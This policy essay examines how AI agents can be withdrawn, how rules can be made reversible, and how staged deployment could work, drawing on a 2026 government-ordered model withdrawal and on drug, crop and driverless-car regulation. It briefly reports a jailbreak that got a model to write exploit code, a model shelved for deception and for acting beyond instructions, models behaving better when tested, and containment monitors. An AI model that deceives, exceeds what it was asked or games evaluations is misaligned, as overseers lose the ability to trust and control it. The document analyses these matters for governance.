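On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company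 could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. A program Willison was using to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute stopped receiving answers a little over four and a half hours after the order.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic thought the finding was minor.

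Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cites a newspaper report that some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that caused the alarm as misleading.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stopping the models had taken less than five hours, but restarting them took nearly three weeks because Anthropic and the government first had to review the evidence and agree on a new safeguard. A regulator that considers only how fast it can halt an agent will overlook the disruption caused by a slow restart.

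Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Foreign organisations lost a tool for defending their systems. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that the restrictions could apply to their own agents if those agents automatically sent requests to a controlled model.

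Some effects outlasted the order. Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that Europeans would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the withdrawal as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

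Europe cannot easily act on that warning. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that the EU depends on outside providers for more than 80% of its key digital products. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, estimated that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure and called for more data centres and chip factories there. Building them would give Europeans another option if the United States cut them off again, but it would also commit them to the kind of large, slow investment that Collingridge advised against.

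The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a fairly easy test of a power to halt. The model had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message that Willison received included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Withdrawing a model that agents had used for two years, with no similar model available, would probably have been much more disruptive.

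A more precise way to cut off access would also have helped. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, Americans could have kept using Fable 5. But that would have meant collecting proof of nationality from everyone, which is a lot to ask of users just to prepare for an unusual order.

### Who has the legal power to reverse a release?

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that correcting a technology takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. In June the technical part was easy because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled, but the legal authority was less certain.

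The government had not published its legal basis when Rozenshtein wrote, but he thought it had probably used the Export Administration Regulations. These allow the Commerce Department to impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but thought it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review also describes the regulations as a strained fit.

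Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that four months later, the administration had still not published its new framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. An unclear power to block models may be quick to use, but companies cannot tell how to avoid a block or restore a blocked model.

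Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any resulting commitments legally binding. The Next Web reported in August that it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's estimated revenue of nearly $47 billion a year, 3% would be about $1.4 billion.

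These powers also have limits. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it could not have kept Fable 5 there when it was withdrawn in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the Commission could only assess the effects and call for more technological independence. A recall would not delete published weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts most research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

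### Can rules be reversible too?

A rule about agents may also turn out to be a mistake, and legislators can make it easier to correct. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review date only obliges someone to examine the rule, which stays in force if they do nothing. A temporary order lasts for a short period and often needs no vote. The choice matters because legislatures are busy, so the outcome that requires no vote is likely.

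Sunset clauses have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept an expiry date on the other two, including a power to obtain business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used that power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the power lapse.

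Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave the House of Commons a vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. MPs renewed them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. MPs had to accept or reject the powers as a whole, which made it hard to remove one bad provision. Ministers ended some powers early, and most of the rest expired after two years.

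The two emergency laws suggest that legislators tend to renew a rule unless they have learned something new about it, though two cases are too few to show how often reviews change rules. An expiry date gave Congress an occasion to act in 2015, but Congress acted because of what Snowden had revealed. Without incident reports or other new evidence, a review of rules on AI agents would also be unlikely to change them.

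Frequent reviews cannot fully make up for weak ones. If each review independently has probability *q* of removing a mistaken rule, the rule will last for 1/*q* reviews on average. A mistaken rule that is reviewed every two years, with a one-in-four chance of removal each time, will last eight years on average. Legislators could shorten that time by reviewing the rule more often, though the "if-then" triggers that Xavier recommends may work better.

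Permissions for agents can expire in the same way. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving an agent a limited amount of computing power that runs out at the end of each period. Verified people who benefit from the agent, and people it harms, then pay to support or oppose another period. The agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, so that small changes in opinion do not keep switching it on and off. The proposal is a mathematical model, and its main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people who decide its future. Chandra and colleagues limit it to agents whose effects are reversible, because they consider such a vote inappropriate where harm could be catastrophic or permanent.

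Rules can also change too easily. Chatham House argues that the rapid changes in US policy in June confused markets and made international cooperation harder. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have placed model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that, as a result, the government probably could not have used the list to control Anthropic's models a year later. A sunset clause causes fewer of these problems because companies and officials know years ahead when a rule might end.

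### Objections to relying on reversibility

Keeping decisions reversible costs money. A developer that keeps an old model available has to run it on computers that could run a newer one, and an office whose staff keep practicing the agent's work gives up part of what the agent saves. Genus and Stirling describe the general problem as a trade-off between flexibility and economies of scale. Paying for flexibility makes little sense where mistakes are small and rare. For example, a shop does not need a second supplier for an agent that suggests product descriptions.

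A developer that expects to withdraw a bad update within days also has less reason to test it thoroughly, although the update may reach hundreds of millions of people first. In the earlier sum, faster removal lowers *t*₃ but may lead the developer to accept a larger *h*. Suppose a company withdraws a bad update after two days instead of ten, but releases it to ten times as many people. The total damage over those days doubles, from 10*h* to 20*h*. Regulators could discourage this by making developers pay for the harm an update does before they withdraw it.

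The power to reverse a decision also gives its holder influence over everyone who depends on the technology. The US government could switch Fable 5 off in June, and European users could neither prevent this nor appeal to anyone they had elected. Genus and Stirling found this gap in Collingridge's work. A fair procedure would let the people affected by an order ask for a quick review, which might also have restored the models in less than three weeks.

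Some harms are done before anyone can react. If an agent at a clinic accidentally posts patients' records online, staff may take the file down within ten minutes, but they cannot know who has copied it. Nearly all of the harm is in *R*, which a faster response does not reduce. For actions like this, the clinic has to rely on limits set beforehand, such as giving the agent no way to send records outside the building.

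## How would staged deployment work for AI agents?

Staged deployment lets an organisation start using an AI agent without knowing how often it will fail, because tight limits keep early mistakes small. Drug companies have worked this way for decades, and AI companies have tried it since 2019. But the method reveals little about rare failures, and it is useless if nobody is willing to stop the deployment.

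### What does a stage need?

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. For the first month, the agent can refund up to $50 at a time, and only to customers in one region. Staff check a random sample of 400 refunds. The retailer has decided in advance to extend the agent to the whole country if staff find no more than four mistakes. The head of customer service can switch the agent off at any time.

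Each stage of a deployment limits the agent's users, permissions or tasks. It also has an outcome that people monitor, a threshold they set beforehand, and someone with the power to stop the agent. A stage works badly if any of these is missing. Suppose a retailer uses an agent to issue refunds. If nobody checks a sample of them, the retailer will hear mostly from customers who received too little, because those who received too much seldom complain. If managers choose the threshold after finding six mistakes, they will be tempted to decide that six is acceptable. And if the head of customer service decides when to stop the agent but earns a bonus from the money it saves, the agent may keep running longer than it should.

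A limit on how many actions an agent can take is especially useful when nobody can measure the risk. If the agent can make at most 1,000 refunds a day, of up to $50 each, its mistaken refunds cannot cost more than $50,000 a day, however often it fails.

Someone also has to be responsible for stopping a deployment. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer, the company that built the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

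### Drugs, crops and driverless cars

Regulators already use stages for several technologies whose effects are hard to predict.

| Part of a stage | Drug trials | Genetically modified crops in the EU | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Dose and number of people | Containment and area planted | Roads, speeds, hours and whether a safety driver is present |
| What people observe | Side effects, then benefits against a comparison group | Effects on health and the environment | Collisions, distance driven and how often a safety driver takes over |
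| Threshold | Usually a statistical test of benefit, often with written stopping rules for harm | An official judgement that the earlier steps were safe | An official judgement, with no fixed collision rate |
| Who can stop | The company, ethics committees and the regulator | National authorities | The Department of Motor Vehicles |

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases, first on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to several hundred patients, and then on up to several thousand. The US Food and Drug Administration estimates that about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third, so only about 6% or 7% pass all three. Companies drop most of the drugs they test, and they plan their budgets accordingly.

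Even a small stage can go wrong if everything in it happens at once. In March 2006 doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. The dose was 1/500 of one that had been safe in animals. Within hours all six men were seriously ill, and their organs began to fail. All of them survived, but if the doctors had waited a day after the first man, they would have harmed one person instead of six. An expert group later recommended spacing out the first doses of such drugs. Similarly, an operator who plans to run 1,000 copies of an agent can start one and check its work before starting the rest.

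Directive 2001/18, the EU's law on releasing genetically modified organisms, has a "step by step" principle. Growers may reduce containment and increase the scale of a release only if an evaluation of the earlier steps shows that the next step is safe. A company typically moves from the greenhouse to small field trials and then applies to sell the crop. Permission to sell lasts at most ten years and comes with a monitoring plan.

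The directive lets officials decide where the threshold lies, and EU governments have often disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough. By the mid-2020s European farmers were growing only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998 under an earlier law. Supporters of these crops consider this proof that a vague threshold can become a ban, while opponents think the caution was justified. Under a numerical threshold, governments would have had to say what evidence they wanted, though this would not have settled the dispute.

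California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. In August 2023 a state commission allowed Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet.

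On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video.

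The DMV could act quickly because it already had the legal power to do so. The suspension moved Cruise back to an earlier stage, where it could still test cars with a safety driver. But the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence, and three weeks passed between the accident and the suspension. A regulator of AI agents would have the same problem unless it could obtain the agents' records directly.

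### What does a clean record prove?

An agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure may still fail quite often. The calculation is the same as for *Challenger*'s nine successful flights. After *n* independent clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the rate that would give such a record a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If it then does a million tasks a day, it could fail as many as 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 clean tasks cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the agent would need to complete three million tasks without a failure.

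A trial can still be useful after a few failures. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure, 6.3/*n* after two and 14.4/*n* after eight. An organisation can therefore allow some failures, provided it sets the limit before the trial.

Very rare harms take enormous trials to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

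The rule of three also relies on assumptions that agents often break. Suppose the 3,000 tasks come from 30 offices, with 100 from each. Tasks in the same office resemble each other, so the full set provides less information than 3,000 unrelated tasks would. A common correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number in each group and *r* measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.1, the 3,000 tasks provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.1%, or 11,000 failures a day at a million tasks a day. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability (its ability to succeed under given conditions) from its reliability across repeated trials. A single long trial in similar offices may provide little evidence of reliability elsewhere.

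An agent's tasks and the threats it faces also change between stages. Early users tend to be enthusiasts with simple tasks. Criminals may ignore an agent that handles 50 payments a day and start studying it when it handles 50,000. A pilot without incidents therefore provides almost no evidence about how the agent will fare against attackers who become interested only after it expands.

Developers also keep changing the agent. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September 2026 and had planned another for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). At 100 tasks a day, an office would need 30 days to reach 3,000 tasks, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

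The bound also holds only if people notice every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles to 1 in 500. Evaluation awareness can make the bound even less reliable if an agent behaves better when it suspects a test.

Finally, a developer may be able to repeat a trial until the agent passes. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the developer makes a trivial change after each failed trial and restarts the count, the developer has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean record in ten attempts. Anyone who relies on a clean record needs to know how many trials came before it.

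### Staged releases from GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI with GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

The stages gave researchers time to study the model, but OpenAI had announced no measurable threshold for moving to the next stage. It also published the weights each time, so it could withhold later versions but not recall those already released. In August two computer science graduates released their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI later kept its stronger models on computers it controlled, so it could cut off users who misused the models.

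In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access more tightly, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Selecting users limits misuse by people outside those organisations, but it does much less to limit harm from the model's own mistakes, because a trusted bank may give an agent more access than an ordinary user could.

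In June 2026 a US executive order called for an earlier stage, a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. If officials ran 1,000 realistic tasks a day for 30 days and saw no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. That would be useful for common failures. But the framework is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which results would count as failures. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement, so officials who find a serious problem have to either persuade the company to wait or rely on another law, as they did when they forced the withdrawal of Fable 5.

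OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI gave this rating. The rating required stronger safeguards for the release but did not prevent it, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month.

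On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. Gangwar reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which is where these faults would do the most damage.

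This is good evidence that a company will sometimes stop at the last stage before release, even under intense competition, but weaker evidence that the thresholds are set correctly. OpenAI set the thresholds, ran the tests and decided what to publish about them, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or how narrowly earlier models passed.

### Should stronger models have to wait?

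Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal delay that would apply to developers' internal use of AI models, which customers never see. Developers increasingly use their newest model to help build the next one. If each model speeds up work on its successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement, people could lose track of what they are building. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace of the most advanced AI.

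Anthropic has asked Congress to consider a speed limit in the form of a 60-to-90-day wait. The government would also be able to block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI brings large benefits.

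A waiting period on its own has a limit but no threshold, because it ends on day 60 or 90 whatever evaluators have found. It becomes a proper stage only when combined with the testing that Amodei also proposes and an authority that can extend the wait if the tests go badly.

Legislators would also have to define "significantly more capable". If the wait applied only to improvements of 20% or more on some scale, a company could make seven successive improvements of 10% each and nearly double its model's score without waiting. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

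Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. This boundary will be hard to enforce because using a model to find errors in a training program may make the next model both safer and more capable.

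David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

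The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. According to Parekh, Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small custom models would be exempt. But a start-up about to catch up with the leaders would have to pay for audits and evaluators just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection, because it most hurts whichever company has the strongest model, and Anthropic is among the leaders.

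*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which responded to Amodei's first essay in September, shares the suspicion of Anthropic's motives but draws the opposite conclusion. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and that regulation can change them. But he objects to letting AI companies police themselves, especially one that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be sensible, but legislators should get advice on the details from people who do not work for AI companies.

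### How do stages fail?

A scheme that started with a small public release would not have prevented the attacks of July 2026, which happened during testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

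In November OpenAI described its safeguards in three stages: research, internal use, and external use. *Managing frontier AI risk* gives containment as the main protection in research and adds alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if a monitor detects that a model has connected. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, but this speed provides little protection if a monitor takes six hours to raise an alarm.

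OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually match the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power, which set out the evidence that a system is safe enough, but admits that this will be difficult because new behaviour appears at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has also let assessors from four outside organisations work on site. They can look for problems that staff have missed, though OpenAI can still decide to go ahead.

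Competition puts pressure on companies at every stage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links investor pressure to the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends. At the rate METR measured, the time horizons of a rival's models would grow by about 9% in 14 days and by nearly 80% in 90. These figures exaggerate how far a company would fall behind by waiting, because it could continue its research with older models, but they show why few would choose the longer period unless their rivals did too.

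Suppose another month of testing would prevent $500 million of expected harm, of which the developer would have to pay $100 million. If the developer would lose $200 million in sales to a rival during that month, skipping the test would save it money but leave society worse off. Making every developer wait would prevent most of the lost sales, since customers would have no newer rival product to switch to. Making the developer pay for more of the harm would also work. A voluntary promise changes neither the lost sales nor the developer's share of the harm. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

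Companies can also change a threshold when they get close to it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

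A serious argument for such changes is that if a careful company stops and the others do not, the most powerful models will come from less careful companies. But every company can use that argument, and it is most persuasive when the race is close, which is also when a pause would matter most. Anthropic still showed some restraint under the new policy. By November it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, held back full internal use of another, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay in training. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so customers and governments cannot count on them next year.

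A partial remedy is to borrow a practice from drug trials, where researchers publicly register their main measure of success at the start so others can see whether they changed it after the results came in. AI companies could register their thresholds with a regulator and be allowed to loosen them only after a waiting period and a published explanation. They could still respond to new evidence, but they couldn't quietly loosen a threshold in the week before a launch.

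Open weights defeat staged deployment in a different way, because nobody can halt the deployment after they are published. Directive 2001/18 acknowledges a similar problem with living organisms, which can reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects. A developer could run a model on its own computers for six months before publishing the weights, but those months would show how people use the model with its safeguards in place. Once people have the weights, they can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. The developer would have to remove them itself before publication and test the resulting model.

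A restricted release is also useful only until other developers openly release comparable models. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, where several developers publish their models' weights. Limiting a model to trusted organisations may therefore give defenders several months to prepare, but they gain little if they do not use that time.

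### An illustration: an agent for benefit claims

The following example and its figures are invented. A public agency wants an AI agent to process claims for a housing benefit. The agent reads applications, compares them with official records and calculates what each person should receive. Xavier lists benefits administration among the sensitive public uses of AI and recommends classifying each use partly by how easily people can reverse its errors.

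Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a simple automated system rather than an AI agent, shows why the speed of expansion matters. In 2016 the government used the system to increase checks on past welfare payments from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. The system spread people's annual income evenly over the year, so people with irregular work appeared to have claimed too much. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the method was doubtful, so the scheme also lacked anyone both able and willing to stop it.

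The housing agency first measures how often its own staff make serious errors, meaning a wrong decision about whether someone qualifies or an amount that is wrong by more than $50 a month. It finds such errors in about 1% of claims. It then plans four stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Limit | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Draft decisions that caseworkers do not see | 1,500 claims | No more than 8 serious errors |
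| Assistant | Show drafts to caseworkers and ask claimants for missing documents | 5,000 claims in five offices | Caseworkers catch at least 90 of 100 planted errors |
| Small approvals | Approve claims of up to $500 a month | 200 a day | No more than 8 serious errors in 1,500 rechecked approvals |
| Wider approvals | The same | 800 a day | No further expansion without a public review |

The threshold of eight comes from the earlier formula. With eight errors in 1,500 claims, the upper bound is 14.4/1,500, or 0.96%, just below the staff's rate. A ninth error would raise the bound above 1%.

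In the assistant stage, the agency tests its caseworkers as well as the agent. Caseworkers who see hundreds of good drafts may start to approve them without reading them. Managers therefore insert 100 drafts with deliberate errors and correct any errors a caseworker misses before the decision reaches the claimant.

The agent never refuses a claim, cuts a payment or demands money back, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may be evicted before an appeal succeeds, while the agency can correct a wrong approval in the next month's payment. In the small approvals stage, the agent can approve at most $100,000 a day in first payments. If staff finish their checks within five working days, a completely broken agent could approve no more than $500,000 in that time.

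The stopping rules apply from the first approval:

- The agency suspends the agent at once if it sends a claimant's records to the wrong person or uses a system it has no permission to use.
- Staff recheck 200 random approvals each week, and six or more serious errors halt all approvals.
- Three errors with the same cause in one week halt approvals for that type of claim.

At an error rate of 1%, staff would find six or more errors by chance in about one week in 60. If the rate rose to 5%, they would detect the change in the first week 93% of the time. A rise to 3% would take them nearly two weeks to detect on average. The rule about shared causes partly makes up for this delay, because one misread form can affect many claimants in the same way. As Xavier advises, these suspensions take effect automatically, and only the restart needs a decision.

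An official outside the team that bought the agent decides when to restart it, and a deputy covers any absence. The agency compensates claimants for the agent's errors and recovers what it can from the supplier, so claimants don't have to wait while the two argue about blame.

The limit is 800 approvals a day because staff could process about that many claims if the agent were halted. The agency can recall 40 trained people from other duties, and each can process about 20 claims a day. If the agent were approving 2,000 claims a day, a halt would leave 1,200 unprocessed each day, and managers would be under great pressure to switch it back on.

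Whenever the supplier changes the model, the agent has to return to the shadow stage. Rechecking 1,500 approvals at 200 a week takes seven and a half weeks, so an agent whose model changed every month would never complete the later stages. The agency therefore needs a contract that keeps the same version available for at least a year, apart from urgent security repairs. The agency also keeps the agent away from other organisations' agents, which it could not control. If landlords' agents began sending in rent records automatically, the agency would have to treat that as a new stage with its own limits.

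An average error rate can hide serious problems in small groups. If 5% of claimants need an interpreter, a sample of 1,500 will include only about 75 of them. Even if the agent makes no errors in those 75 cases, its error rate for that group could be as high as 4%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the agency would need to check about 300 of the group's claims and find no errors.

Some people will also give up when the agent keeps asking for documents they don't have. They never receive a decision, so a sample of decisions will miss them. The agency should count abandoned applications in the five offices that use the agent, compare the count with that of similar offices that don't, and phone some of the people who gave up.

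## What kind of body could assess AI agents now?

Legislators need someone to tell them whether a plan like the housing agency's makes sense and what it overlooks. Parliamentary assessment bodies can weigh the social choices, but most work slowly, and they rarely get to examine a model before its release. Government testing institutes and independent evaluators are quicker and have better access to models, but they mostly leave the social choices to others. An assessor of AI agents would have to do both kinds of work, and current laws would give it only part of the information it needs.

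### How quickly does an assessment go out of date?

OTA's full studies typically took 18 to 24 months. If agents' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured, it will grow 32-fold during an 18-month study:

2^(18/3.6) = 2⁵ = 32

A horizon of 27 hours at the start would grow to about 860 hours, or more than 20 working weeks, by the end. The trend may not last that long, and a horizon 32 times as long does not make an agent 32 times as dangerous. But if the authors tested agents in the first month, readers would learn about systems that hardly anyone still used.

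The legal and political parts of a study go out of date much more slowly than the parts on agents' abilities. Whoever should pay when this year's agent buys the wrong thing should probably also pay when next year's does. An assessor could therefore publish a short update on agents' abilities every three months and keep the legal and political analysis in a separate, longer report. Between quarterly updates, the horizon would grow by a factor of at most 1.8, not counting growth while each update is being written. This schedule requires a few people who follow agents permanently, because a team assembled for a single request spends its first months learning the subject and then disbands.

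Legislators also need advice that does not depend on predicting the trend correctly. Suppose a parliament is considering three policies for agents that make payments. Analysts estimate what each would cost in fraud, errors and paperwork under two forecasts. (These figures are invented.)

| Policy | Cost if agents improve slowly | Cost if agents improve fast | Largest gap from the cheapest policy |
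|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| Daily spending limits and compulsory records | $20 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| A licence for every agent | $70 million | $50 million | $60 million |

Spending limits cost more than the cheapest policy under both forecasts, but never by more than $10 million, so Parliament could adopt them without deciding which forecast to believe. Analysts still have to estimate the costs and think of the right forecasts, so this method works much better when they are unsure which outcome will occur than when they don't know what the possible outcomes are.

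### What have parliaments produced on agents?

The Austrian parliament had a six-page paper on agents by May 2025. ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025) comes from the technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, working with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. Many of its questions are legal, such as who bears the loss if an agent makes a payment that its user never intended, and which contracts an agent can validly conclude. Another question is how users can know that an agent has booked the cheapest flight, and not one from a company that does business with the agent's developer.

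ÖAW-ITA then considered which EU laws might apply. Agents in general probably do not fall into the AI Act's high-risk category, though the Act's bans might cover an agent that exploits vulnerable people. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains very large platforms, covers "virtual assistants". Its drafters were thinking of Siri and Alexa, but the definition is broad enough that the EU could regulate a dominant developer of agents as a gatekeeper. The legal analysis has held up better than the technical part, which described logical reasoning as a weakness of generative AI, whereas by late 2026 GPT-6 Astra was solving hard mathematics problems without writing out its steps.

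GAO followed with a two-page spotlight in September 2025. It posed three policy questions: how to evaluate agents before anyone uses them, what monitoring would catch unintended consequences, and how agents will affect jobs. It also cited a study in which the best agent completed only about 30% of software tasks on its own. Fourteen months later, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in METR's tests. The questions are still good, but GAO did not set out possible answers and their consequences, whereas OTA would have done so in a full report.

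The Bundestag's research committee approved a TAB study of the potential and risks of AI agents on 24 June 2026. Parliamentary groups and committees had proposed about 50 subjects that spring, which TAB turned into plans for three full projects and nine shorter studies. It will carry these out one after another until the end of 2027, so the agent study could appear as late as 18 months after approval, more than two and a half years after the Austrian paper. TAB will also write six topic briefs. It completed more full assessments than short studies in 2024 and 2025, so it appears to be moving towards quicker work.

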